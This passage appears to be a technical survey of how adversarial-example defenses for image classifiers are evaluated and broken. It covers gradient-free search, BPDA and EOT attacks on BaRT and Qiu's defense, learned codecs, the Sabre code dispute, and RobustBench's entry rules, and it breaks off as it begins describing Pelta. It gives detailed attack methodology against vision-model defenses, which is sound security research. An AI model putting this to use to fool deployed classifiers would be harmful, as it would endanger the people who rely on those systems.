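Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss is $3a-b$, so the true gradient is $(3,-1)$. With $v=(1,1)$ the estimate is $(2,2)$, and with $v=(1,-1)$ it is $(4,-4)$. Both are wrong, but their average is $(3,-1)$. In a CIFAR-10 image, two evaluations give a rough estimate for all 3,072 color values at once, while testing each value separately would take 6,144. Because $\delta$ is a finite distance, comparing the two losses also detects jumps that a derivative misses.

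A score-based random search proposes a random change, keeps it if the loss rises, and otherwise tries another, without estimating a gradient. Decision-based attacks work even when the model returns only its top label. A typical one starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it toward the original photograph, checking at every step that the label stays wrong. The attack succeeds if the image gets within the permitted distance of the original. Tramèr and colleagues write that decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if the attacker runs them for long enough.

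### Hard to find and absent

Hiding a password is sound protection because a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was, even though trying every possible string would find it. An attacker can learn much more from a k-WTA network, because its average loss over nearby images still slopes toward adversarial examples.

Uesato and colleagues put the difference between hidden and absent into a formula. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the worst permitted version of each image, and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ its average loss on the images that a particular attack $f$ finds. They define the model's obscurity to that attack as

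$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

A model with few adversarial examples has a low worst-case loss, while one whose adversarial examples are just hard to find has a high worst-case loss and high obscurity. When a stronger attack is found, the obscurity under the weaker attack must be at least the difference between the losses the two attacks reach. By this definition, how hard adversarial examples are to find depends on the attack.

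The table shows accuracy before and after Uesato and colleagues' stronger attacks. They used PGD where a defense had useful gradients and gradient-free search where it didn't. They also standardized the test conditions, so the earlier figures differ somewhat from those in the original papers.

| Defense | Limit in brightness levels | Earlier evaluation | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 75% | under 10% |
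| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 47% | under 47% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations (ImageNet) | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2 | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 2 | 75% | 0% |

Against PixelDefend, a search that used no derivative through the purifier reached about the same figure as BPDA's 9% at the same limit. Both attacks found images that PixelDefend fails to protect. A defender who rejects BPDA's figure because its derivative is approximate still has to explain the search's result.

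Adversarial training lost very little under the same attacks, so they don't break every defense. The guided denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, was originally evaluated against a different attacker. Uesato and colleagues' 0% result applies to an attacker with full access, and they still count the denoiser as real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defense it uses.

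### k-WTA against attackers without the weights

Tramèr and colleagues' attack needs about two million evaluations per image (20,000 at each of 100 steps). A researcher with a copy of the network can run that many, but someone who pays for each query or faces a daily limit might not be able to.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested an attacker who needs fewer queries per image. This attacker has some of the training images, labels them by querying the defended network, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to make adversarial images, so this is a transfer attack and does use derivatives. Mahmood and colleagues expected to fill a gap, because they understood Tramèr and colleagues to have suggested a query attack on k-WTA without trying one. The misprinted formula could easily give that impression.

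The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted attack that adds momentum to repeated gradient steps. Neither network had adversarial training.

| What the attacker has | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| All training images, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 1% of training images, plus queries | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25%, plus queries | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50%, plus queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
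| 100%, plus queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

In this test k-WTA gave no meaningful protection, and it did worse than no defense once the attacker had a reasonable amount of data. Mahmood and colleagues describe it as performing about the same as no defense or slightly worse. They attribute the difference to lower accuracy on clean images, which they trace to the software they used. But clean accuracy was only 5 points lower, which seems too little to explain gaps of 24 to 26 points. On Fashion-MNIST, with all the training images and queries, the k-WTA network was about 5 points worse than the undefended one.

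A substitute network with ordinary activations has no dense jumps, so an attacker can use its gradient even when the target's is hidden. The substitute only has to learn roughly where the target's class boundaries are, and k-WTA doesn't seem to make that harder.

### Where gradient-free search fails

Randomness is the main difficulty. Mahmood and colleagues left out query-only attacks because earlier work had found that even a little noise can defeat them. SPSA compares two losses, and if the defense draws new random numbers for each evaluation, the difference may come mostly from those draws. The attacker can average many comparisons, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of their number, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons as a deterministic defense would need.

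The model's outputs can also be too coarse for a particular search. If a model returns only its top label, the two inputs that SPSA compares usually get the same label, so the estimated gradient is zero. A decision-based attack would still work. Rounding the scores has a similar effect if the search's steps are too small to change the rounded values.

Researchers also use gradient-free attacks to check their own models. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), for example, uses SPSA to test whether a model's robustness comes from obfuscated gradients. If SPSA finds no adversarial examples that PGD missed, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too noisy or too short.

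Ignoring an informative gradient wastes effort. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. On models trained against such attacks, a gradient method left 75–84% of images unbroken, while a random search called Sparse-RS left 35–61%. On one ImageNet model, with 50 pixels to change, the gradient method did better, leaving 30.5% unbroken compared with 40.3% for the random search. A researcher who ran only one of them would have overestimated the robustness of some of these models. The paper's own attack combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to propose changes and keeps a change only if it makes the real model's loss worse.

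## Transformations that are hard to approximate

When an attack with an approximate gradient fails, either the defense is robust or the approximation is bad. The identity approximation works against light JPEG compression but fails when a transformation changes the image greatly or unpredictably, so the defense can look much stronger than it is.

### How a wrong slope misdirects an attack

Let $v=\nabla_z\,\ell(z)$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss at the transformed image $z=g(x)$. An attacker who uses the identity approximation moves the original image a small distance $\eta$ along $v$. The transformed image then moves by about $\eta J_g v$, and the loss changes by about

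$$\eta\,v^{\top}J_g\,v$$

If the transformation barely changes its input, $J_g$ is close to the identity matrix and the change is about $\eta\|v\|_2^2$, which is positive. If it moves pixels around, the product can be zero or negative.

Suppose a defense swaps the two pixels of an image $x$ to produce $z$, and the classifier's loss is $3z_1-z_2$. The identity approximation gives the gradient $(3,-1)$, so PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second. But the loss in terms of the original pixels is $3x_2-x_1$, so the correct gradient is $(-1,3)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the identity direction lowers the loss by 0.04, making misclassification less likely, while the same size step in the correct direction raises the loss by 0.04.

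Now suppose the defense swaps the pixels only half the time. The average loss is $x_1+x_2$, so the attacker should raise both pixels. The identity approximation gives the gradient $(3,-1)$ whether or not the swap happens. A sign-gradient step then raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by the same amount, which leaves the average loss unchanged. Averaging over more draws doesn't help, because every draw has the same error.

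A crop that shifts a photograph's content by 40 pixels causes a milder form of this problem. The attacker changes one part of the picture using a gradient computed for another part. That change is mostly unrelated to the true gradient for the part being changed, so their dot product is usually near zero and the attack makes little progress.

Swaps and crops have derivatives, so an attacker can use the exact ones. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) resampled images the way a retina does, densely at a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. They computed the true gradient through the resampling, so they didn't need an approximation. The resampling helped against small changes, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0% once the limit on the size of the changes reached 0.05.

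### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak transformations into one defense, called BaRT. They claimed that it held up after accounting for obfuscated gradients. The team's account, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, describes 25 transformations, including noise, color reduction and changes to an image's frequencies. The defense randomly selects up to 10 of them for each image. The designers had confirmed that they could defeat every transformation on its own, but they expected the combination to hold because a single change to the image would have to survive all the possible sequences.

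They attacked BaRT by combining BPDA with averaging. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation on the backward pass, and averaged gradients over up to 40 draws. The table shows how often the right label for an ImageNet image was the model's first choice, and how often it was among the first five.

| Model | No attack, first choice | Attacked, first choice | Attacked, first five |
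|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| BaRT with 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| BaRT with 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The advertised 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. Targeted attacks on the version with 10 transformations never succeeded. NVIDIA also counts the computing time an attacker needs in the defense's favor, since running all the attacks took almost a year on its DGX machines. As Mahmood and colleagues point out, the original evaluation included no black-box attacks. It therefore could not have shown a black-box attack beating a white-box one, which would be a warning sign.

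Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested the imitation networks. Raff's team helped with details but could not release the code or weights, so Sitawarin's team rebuilt BaRT and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The next table gives accuracy with perturbations limited to 16 brightness levels. All attacks used 40 steps and averaged over random draws.

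| Attacker's gradient | Nearly all BaRT transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity approximation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

The right-hand column tests the imitation networks better, because there the researchers could compare them with exact gradients. Using the networks overstated the defense's accuracy by 39 points, and even treating every transformation as the identity worked better. For JPEG and color reduction, the gradients are exact only for a slightly altered defense, because Sitawarin and colleagues used Shin and Song's smooth rounding on both the forward and backward passes.

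They suggest four reasons why the networks failed:

- Each network has six layers with small filters, so an output pixel depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions. A crop of a 224-pixel image can move content much farther than that.
- Training may have settled on a poor imitation.
- The designers trained the networks on untouched photographs, but during an attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already altered.
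- The gradient passes through up to ten networks in a row, and one bad one can spoil the result.

A network can resemble a transformation in its outputs but not in its gradients, although NVIDIA's post argues that similar outputs should mean similar gradients. The errors here were large enough for this to matter. The rebuilt networks all had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which still allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 16 levels, so a network could meet this error threshold and still get the effect of an adversarial change completely wrong.

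These results show that the method behind the published 36% can miss most of the adversarial examples that an attack with a better gradient finds. They don't replace that figure, which comes from a different dataset and a different copy of the defense.

### When exact gradients are not enough

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their strengths automatically. On Imagenette, it classified 89.0% of clean images correctly and 70.8% of images under an ordinary EOT attack with exact gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

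No approximation was to blame for the 64-point gap. The trouble was noise: gradients from different random draws disagreed so much that PGD wandered. The new attack reduces the disagreement in several ways. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the network's raw scores into $F$, and then maximizes

$$\max_{j\ne y}F_j-F_y$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. It also gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, and it combines several running averages of past gradients. With the running averages but the old loss, accuracy fell only to 23%. With the new loss and the reweighting but no running averages, it fell only to 51%.

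Applying the transformations in the same order for every draw within a step reduced the ordinary attack's figure from 70.8% to 51.4%. Fixing the order biases the gradient estimate, since the defense itself shuffles the order, but also makes it less noisy. An attacker may therefore do better with a slightly biased, steady gradient than with an unbiased, noisier one.

AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, left the defense with 85.5% accuracy, even with averaging. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification, which may be luck when the defense is random. An ordinary adversarially trained network kept 37.1% accuracy under attack at the same limit. The tuned defense was therefore far weaker than the standard alternative, although two common evaluation methods made it look about twice as strong.

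### A defense designed to break BPDA

BaRT's designers wanted their transformations to be hard to survive. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, set out to defeat the approximation itself. Their preprocessing function $g$ should have four properties:

1. It preserves the classifier's answers on clean images.
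2. Its output is far from its input, so $g(x)\not\approx x$.
3. It is random.
4. It is non-differentiable.

The second property is meant to counter the identity approximation, which Qiu's team treats as the essence of BPDA. The fourth is meant to counter EOT, which needs a differentiable function.

The threat model is as generous to the attacker as any in this literature. The attacker knows the network, its weights, the defense and all its parameters, and lacks only the random numbers. Qiu and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle to reject the assumption that an attacker doesn't know the defense. They allow a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and credit that limit to Athalye and colleagues. If they took it from the misprint in that paper's text, they allowed the attacker ten times the intended change, which puts the defense at a disadvantage.

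The better version combines two operations. Feature distillation is a form of JPEG compression with a quantization table adjusted to what neural networks rely on. Random distortion over grids then divides the image into cells, stretches or squeezes each cell by a random amount, and drops the pixels that no longer fit. The table shows results for targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with 95% accuracy before any attack.

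| Attack | Accuracy | Given the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 57% | 2% |
| BPDA with averaging over 30 draws | 58% | 7% |
| EOT through the distortion only, 50 rounds | 40% | 40% |
| EOT through the distortion only, 10,000 rounds | 8% | 90% |

The abstract reports a success rate under 7% against the strongest attacks, but the last two rows, which come from the same paper, contradict it. The attacker in those rows leaves feature distillation out of the search, averages gradients through the random distortion, and tests each candidate on the complete defense. The distortion only moves pixels around, so it is easy to handle once the attacker differentiates it. The success rate was under 7% because that version of BPDA worked badly.

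Qiu and colleagues call the successful attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. But it reached a 50% success rate after 59 rounds, which would take about seven minutes at that speed. They also assume that the defense would stop untargeted attacks in the same way, but their figures suggest otherwise. Under BPDA with averaging, only 7% of the images received the chosen label, yet accuracy fell by 37 points, so many others received a different wrong label, which counts as success in an untargeted attack.

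The defenders responded to the successful attack by applying feature distillation two or three times. With three applications, the attack didn't reach 50% success within 10,000 rounds. An attack that leaves a transformation out of its search works less well the more that transformation changes the input, so the result may show only that this particular shortcut stopped working.

A later experiment with ordinary JPEG shows that repeating a transformation can make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) defended a classifier by compressing each image 50 times. The classifier kept 67.9% accuracy against an attack that computed its gradient through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when the attack computed the gradient through a single round. Feature distillation may not behave the same way, but the obvious experiment is to try the single-round attack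 on it.

### Learned codecs and trained stand-ins

*Keep It Real* mainly studies learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress and restore images. Some are designed to stay close to the original pixels, and others to be realistic, meaning that the restored images as a group are hard to tell from natural photographs. A realistic codec may discard the texture of a tree's leaves and generate a plausible replacement. Two codecs in the study, CRDR and MRIC, have a setting that controls how realistic the restored images are.

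Räber's team attacked each codec using its exact gradient, the identity approximation, and the gradient of a U-Net trained to imitate that codec. A U-Net processes an image at several scales, so it can follow changes over a wider area than BaRT's imitation networks. The team added noise to most of the training images to resemble an attack. Both approximations require only running the codec, not differentiating it. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 at a limit of 8 brightness levels.

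| Codec | No attack | Exact gradient | Identity | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG (smoothed for the exact column) | 70.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC, a realistic relative of Hyperprior | 61.5% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

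Hyperprior reverses the pattern seen with BaRT. Its exact gradient was useless to the attack, but both approximations broke it. Replacing the exact gradient with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy, which confirmed that the gradient carried no usable information. The identity approximation did worst on the codecs that invent detail, as expected, since they change texture unpredictably. The U-Net did much better on those codecs, but it had 100 steps and the other two attacks had 10, so the columns aren't a fair comparison of the gradients.

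High-realism CRDR and MRIC resisted attacks most. Räber and colleagues suggest that this is because realistic restorations contain fewer of the artifacts that confuse a classifier, and because invented detail can hide what remains of the adversarial change. They argue that this is real robustness and not gradient masking, since attacks with larger perturbation limits reduce accuracy to nearly zero, so the gradients must be useful. They also point out that the loss surface is about equally rough at low and high realism.

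The number of steps weakens this case. They reran the exact-gradient attack on 5,000 images with more steps.

| PGD steps | Low realism, limit 4 | High realism, limit 4 | Low realism, limit 8 | High realism, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

At a limit of 8 levels, nearly three-quarters of the accuracy measured with 10 steps disappeared. Some advantage for realism remains even after accounting for better accuracy on clean images. At a limit of 4, the high-realism codec kept 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% for the low-realism one.

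The evidence against masking is also weaker than it looks. Both CRDR settings had a loss surface about six times as rough as the bare classifier's, so comparing them shows only that realism adds no further masking. Attacks on high-realism CRDR worked slightly better with gradients computed at a lower realism setting than with the codec's own. According to the paper's own appendix, CRDR still masks gradients to some extent. When Räber's team put CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy under attack fell in every case. Realism may help an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't seem to add protection when combined with other defenses.

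### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have broken a weak defense. Suppose an evaluator gives a new defense an 80% chance of being weak and assumes that a robust one would survive any attack. If an attack that breaks 90% of weak defenses fails, the chance that the defense is weak drops to $0.08/(0.08+0.20)\approx29\%$. If the attack uses a poor approximation of the transformation and breaks only 20% of weak defenses, the chance drops only to $0.64/(0.64+0.20)\approx76\%$. Trying ten variants of the same poor approximation adds little evidence, since they will tend to fail together.

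So the evaluator needs to find out how good the stand-in is. The most direct check is to compare it with exact gradients where those are available, as Sitawarin et al. did for BaRT's imitation networks on the differentiable transformations. An easy check for the opposite fault, a true gradient that is useless, is to replace the gradient with random numbers and see whether the attack gets worse. An evaluator can also simplify the defense during the search, by dropping a component or reducing the number of repetitions, and then test the resulting images on the full defense. If the simplified search does better, as it did against Qiu's defense and repeated JPEG, the original gradient was the problem. Finally, the evaluator should increase the number of steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling, which took more than 1,000 steps in the attack on the tuned random defense.

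None of these checks can establish robustness. *Keep It Real* also reports a small test on a diffusion purifier, which restores images so variably that the U-Net could not imitate it. The U-Net attack left accuracy at 69%, no lower than without an attack. An attack that averaged exact gradients through a lighter version of the purifier reduced accuracy to about 20% at the same limit. An evaluator who had stopped after the U-Net attack would have wrongly concluded that the purifier was robust.

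The burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the claim. A researcher who claims to have broken a defense has to produce misclassified images within the limit, and one working attack is enough. A designer who claims robustness has to show that the attacks in the evaluation could have succeeded. The designer also has the code and weights, which outsiders may have to rebuild, as they did for BaRT. Sitawarin and colleagues go further and recommend that defenses of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test them reliably.

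A designer could fairly object that this rules out a defense for being hard to test, and that no list of attacks is ever complete. But these objections support a narrower claim, such as "no attack we tried got below 58%", rather than a claim of robustness. Designs like Qiu's need more evidence than most because three of the four properties were chosen to make known attacks fail. Those attacks would probably have failed whether or not the defense removed any adversarial examples.

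## Sabre and the claim to resist only gradient-based attacks

BaRT's designers approximated derivatives that were hard to obtain, but the designers of Sabre, a 2024 defense, approximated one they could have computed exactly. This mistake made a vulnerable classifier look robust. In the dispute that followed, Sabre's designers replied that their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks.

Diallo and Patras (2024) presented Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters out some of an image's frequencies, and a neural network then reconstructs the image for the classifier. An unsigned summary of their talk describes a white-box attacker with complete knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters.

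### Results that could not be right

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to two published results that no correct evaluation could produce, including an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST when the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5. An attacker with that limit can turn every digit into the same gray square, which caps accuracy at about 10%.

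The other is a model that is 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under attack. An attacker can always submit the original image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. If both figures cover the same images, the attack corrected the model's prediction on at least 11% of them.

Diallo and Patras replied that accuracy rose because the defense had removed noise from the inputs. That might explain the 94% accuracy, but the figure still doesn't measure robustness. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that does nothing would have been stronger than the ones they used.

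### Four versions of the code

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini traced the results to one line of the evaluation code. Diallo and Patras had wrapped the whole preprocessing step in BPDA, even though it was differentiable. When he removed the wrapper, the attack could use the true gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras said that their first code release had been incomplete. Their next version also rounded the pixel values, a step their paper hadn't described. It supplied a faulty gradient for the backward pass, which pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding step, and the attack began to work.

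The designers replied that this version also needed a change before it would work on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, he emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got neither code nor a description of the change. He published his criticism on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. New code arrived in late May, with about 300 lines changed. It rounded pixel values to eight levels, a step whose gradient was zero. Carlini left the rounding out while searching for adversarial images and restored it to test them.

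On 4 June, Diallo and Patras released a version without the rounding. This time Carlini only had to reverse the direction of the attack's steps to break it. Diallo and Patras don't appear to have commented publicly on the dispute since then.

| Code version | Fault in the evaluation | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a usable gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy |
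| Second | The rounding step had a faulty slope | Added BPDA around the rounding | 21% attack success on binarized MNIST; 100% with rounding to one decimal |
| Late May | The rounding step had a zero gradient | Left rounding out of the search only | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 90% to 0% |
| 4 June | The attack stepped the wrong way | Reversed the steps | 4% accuracy |

Carlini's edits to the code affected only the search, and he put the eight-level rounding back before he counted any successes. This answers a designer who might object that someone who edits the code is no longer attacking the same defense.

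Diallo and Patras have a better objection to the first result. If the released code was incomplete, the 0% applies to that code and not necessarily to the system behind their published figures. They said they left the extra component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method and space was short. Carlini replied that if the defense needs the component, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the version without it should have withstood the attack. The objection matters less given the later results, since he also broke the versions that were supposed to be more complete.

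### Why BPDA weakened one evaluation and corrected the next

BPDA helps an attacker only if its approximation gives a more useful gradient than the derivative it replaces. Sabre's filter and reconstruction network had a usable derivative. Carlini's printed code doesn't specify an approximation, so the BPDA wrapper presumably treated the whole preprocessing step as the identity function. The gradient then gives the attacker no information about which changes the filter will remove.

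Suppose an image has two pixels and a filter replaces both with their average $m$, which removes the fine detail and keeps the overall brightness. The classifier's loss on the filtered image $z$ is $3z_1-2z_2$, which equals $m$ because $z_1=z_2=m$. The identity approximation gives the gradient $(3,-2)$, so PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. This leaves the average unchanged, and therefore the loss too. The true gradient through the filter is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so an attacker following it would raise both pixels, and raising each by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.01.

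The identity approximation worked better for the rounding step in the second version, as it does for bit-depth reduction. The designers' slope was worse than no slope at all, because a gradient that points the wrong way can push the image further from misclassification at every step.

The two success rates for the second version also show that a defense can have a faulty gradient and still provide real protection. Its code set the rounding precision according to the perturbation limit, and for limits of 0.08 or more, it rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. With the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, an attack can then flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding therefore erases most permitted changes, which probably explains why the corrected attack succeeded on only 21% of the images. This protection comes from a simple threshold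 that anyone could put in front of a digit classifier. It wouldn't work for color photographs, which would lose most of their content.

Rounding to one decimal puts the levels 0.1 apart, so an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can move a pixel by three levels. The corrected attack succeeded every time.

A tester could have caught several of these faults with little effort by running the attack once without the wrapper, once without the rounding, and once with the steps reversed, then testing all the resulting images on the complete defense. If any variant does better than the original attack, the original gradient was a poor guide. The reversed attack is a particularly useful check because a correct gradient attack should almost never do worse than one that steps in the opposite direction.

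### The appeal to the threat model

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* prints Diallo and Patras's replies alongside Carlini's criticisms. The replies address the signs of a faulty evaluation but not the attacks that broke the code. In one reply, Diallo and Patras write that their threat model "only considers gradient-based (whitebox) attacks". Carlini answers that anyone who can compute gradients can also discard them.

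Sabre fails even under this restriction, because all four of Carlini's attacks used gradients. The attack on the original code was a conventional gradient attack that followed the exact derivative of the complete defense. The restriction would exclude only other kinds of evidence, such as the gray square, which an attacker can submit without computing anything. A designer could then say that 60% accuracy at a limit of 0.5 is possible against gradient-based attacks. That would be true only because those attacks would have missed an adversarial example that anyone could write down.

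The phrase also equates "gradient-based" with "white-box", although the first describes how an attacker searches and the second what the attacker knows.

### Whether a threat model may exclude an algorithm

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to keep to the stated threat model. This seems to favor Diallo and Patras, who might argue that if designers can limit the size of a change to the input, they should also be able to limit the method of finding it.

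The guide rules out a threat model limited to gradient-based attacks, because it defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a search method is none of these. A defender can restrict an attacker's knowledge and access. For example, a company can keep the weights on its own server, return only the top label, or limit each customer to a thousand queries a day. But it cannot stop someone who has a copy of the model from choosing a different search program.

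Defenders can't enforce a limit on the size of a change or a limit on the attacker's algorithm. But anyone can check the size of the change by comparing the finished image with the original. The image contains no record of whether the attacker found it with a gradient, by random search or by luck. A defense against gradient-based attacks alone would therefore have to treat two identical images differently depending on how they were found, but the classifier's only input is the image.

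The term "gradient-based" would also be hard to define. BPDA follows an approximate gradient, SPSA follows an estimated one, and a transfer attack follows the exact gradient of another model. A designer who makes the claim after seeing an attack can choose whichever definition suits the defense.

Limiting an attacker's resources is different from limiting the attacker's methods. Cryptographers routinely assume that an attacker can perform only a limited amount of computation, then claim security against every method that fits within that limit. A designer who believes that gradients are essential to a practical attack could similarly claim, for example, that no attacker will succeed with fewer than 10,000 model evaluations per image. That claim would be falsifiable, but a gradient-free attack that needed two million evaluations, as the attack on k-WTA did, wouldn't refute it.

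### What the narrower claim would be worth

Let $A$ be the set of all attacks open to someone with a copy of the model, $G$ the gradient-based attacks in that set, and $R(S)$ the robust accuracy when an attacker may use any attack in a set $S$. Since $G$ is part of $A$,

$$R(A)\le R(G)$$

The attacker chooses from $A$, so a user needs to know $R(A)$. A designer who reports $R(G)$ gives only an upper bound on $R(A)$, and the user can't tell from it how much lower $R(A)$ is.

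Whether a classifier resists "gradient-based" attacks can depend on how the term is defined. If it covers only attacks that use the true gradient, an ordinary classifier with a rounding step in front keeps all of its clean accuracy under attack. If it also covers BPDA, the same classifier may keep none, although it classifies every input the same way in both cases.

$R(G)$ is also not the right number for any realistic attacker. Computing a gradient requires running the model forward first, so anyone who can compute gradients can also compare the model's outputs on different images. $R(G)$ would be right only for an attacker who used gradients and then refused to try anything else when they failed.

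In their guide, Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to test a defense: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a model behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines lag behind people. All three require an estimate of the model's greatest vulnerability. A claim to resist one family of algorithms doesn't provide that estimate. They also find no justification for studying a threat model in which the attacker doesn't know that the defense exists, and they call success against such an attacker a bare minimum.

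### How the field turned this into rules

The 2019 guide's checklist covers much of what went wrong with Sabre. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to confirm that accuracy drops to chance when the permitted change is large. They also ask for at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the top label. They ask designers who add a non-differentiable component to explain why they need it and to check that their attack still succeeds when that component is present but the defense is not.

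The last check shows whether an attack fails because the defense is strong or because the attack is broken. For the late-May version of Sabre, this would mean putting only the eight-level rounding in front of an undefended classifier. With the filtering and reconstruction removed, an attack that still failed would fail because of the rounding's zero gradient.

The guide also recommends that designers release the exact model they evaluated, with a simple script that runs the complete defense on one input. It adds that source code can serve as the definitive description of an algorithm when a short conference paper can't hold every detail. Following this advice would have left less room for argument about which version of Sabre produced the published figures.

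Reviewers don't always follow written advice. Carlini found a similar error in a defense that the same conference had accepted a year earlier. Its designers reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is already enough to replace any image with any other.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, enforces its rules at entry. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, explain, it runs the same suite, AutoAttack, on every model, so it accepts only defenses that the suite has a reasonable chance of measuring. The conditions, which still stood in May 2026, are:

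- The model has, in general, nonzero gradients with respect to its input.
- The forward pass is fully deterministic.
- The forward pass contains no optimization loop.

Many of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 would fail at least one of the conditions set by Croce and colleagues. Bit-depth reduction has a zero gradient, image quilting is random, and Defense-GAN runs an optimization loop for every image. The late-May version of Sabre would fail because of its rounding. Croce and colleagues justify the conditions by saying that such defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They exempt defenses with concrete provable guarantees, which is reasonable because a proof that no adversarial example exists within the limit holds whatever attack is used.

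The conditions are a practical filter, and meeting them isn't evidence of robustness. The k-WTA network would satisfy all three, although AutoAttack overestimated its robustness. Croce and colleagues therefore invite attacks designed for particular models and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

The leaderboard excludes defenses that depend on randomness or an inner loop without testing them. Exclusion doesn't show that a defense fails, but the designer still has to build an attack suited to the defense. Progress is also possible under the leaderboard's rules. The strongest CIFAR-10 model in Croce and colleagues' published list keeps 73.71% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while an ordinarily trained model keeps 0%.

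## Gradients kept inside secure hardware

A defender has better grounds for restricting what an attacker can read than for restricting how the attacker may search, as Sabre's designers tried to do. Some processors can enforce a restriction on reading. Pelta, a 2023 defense, uses such a processor to withhold the gradient. The attacker's own device computes it, but in memory the attacker can't read.

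### How Pelta works

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without giving up their data. A server sends the current model to every participant. Each one trains its copy on local data and returns only the changes, which the server combines into a new version. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, consider a participant who follows this protocol honestly but uses the local copy to find adversarial images that will also fool everyone else's copy. For example, the attacker could put stickers on road signs so that other people's cars misread them.

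A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor whose memory is inaccessible even to someone who controls the rest of the device. Pelta uses TrustZone, the version found in many phones. A TrustZone enclave may hold only about 30 MB, while large vision transformers often exceed 500 MB, so Pelta hides only the model's first layers.

Let $b$ be the hidden layers, $a$ the remaining ones, and $u=b(x)$ the values that pass between them. The gradient that an attacker needs is

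$$\nabla_x L = J_b(x)^{\top}\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\nabla_u L$$

The computation runs as follows:

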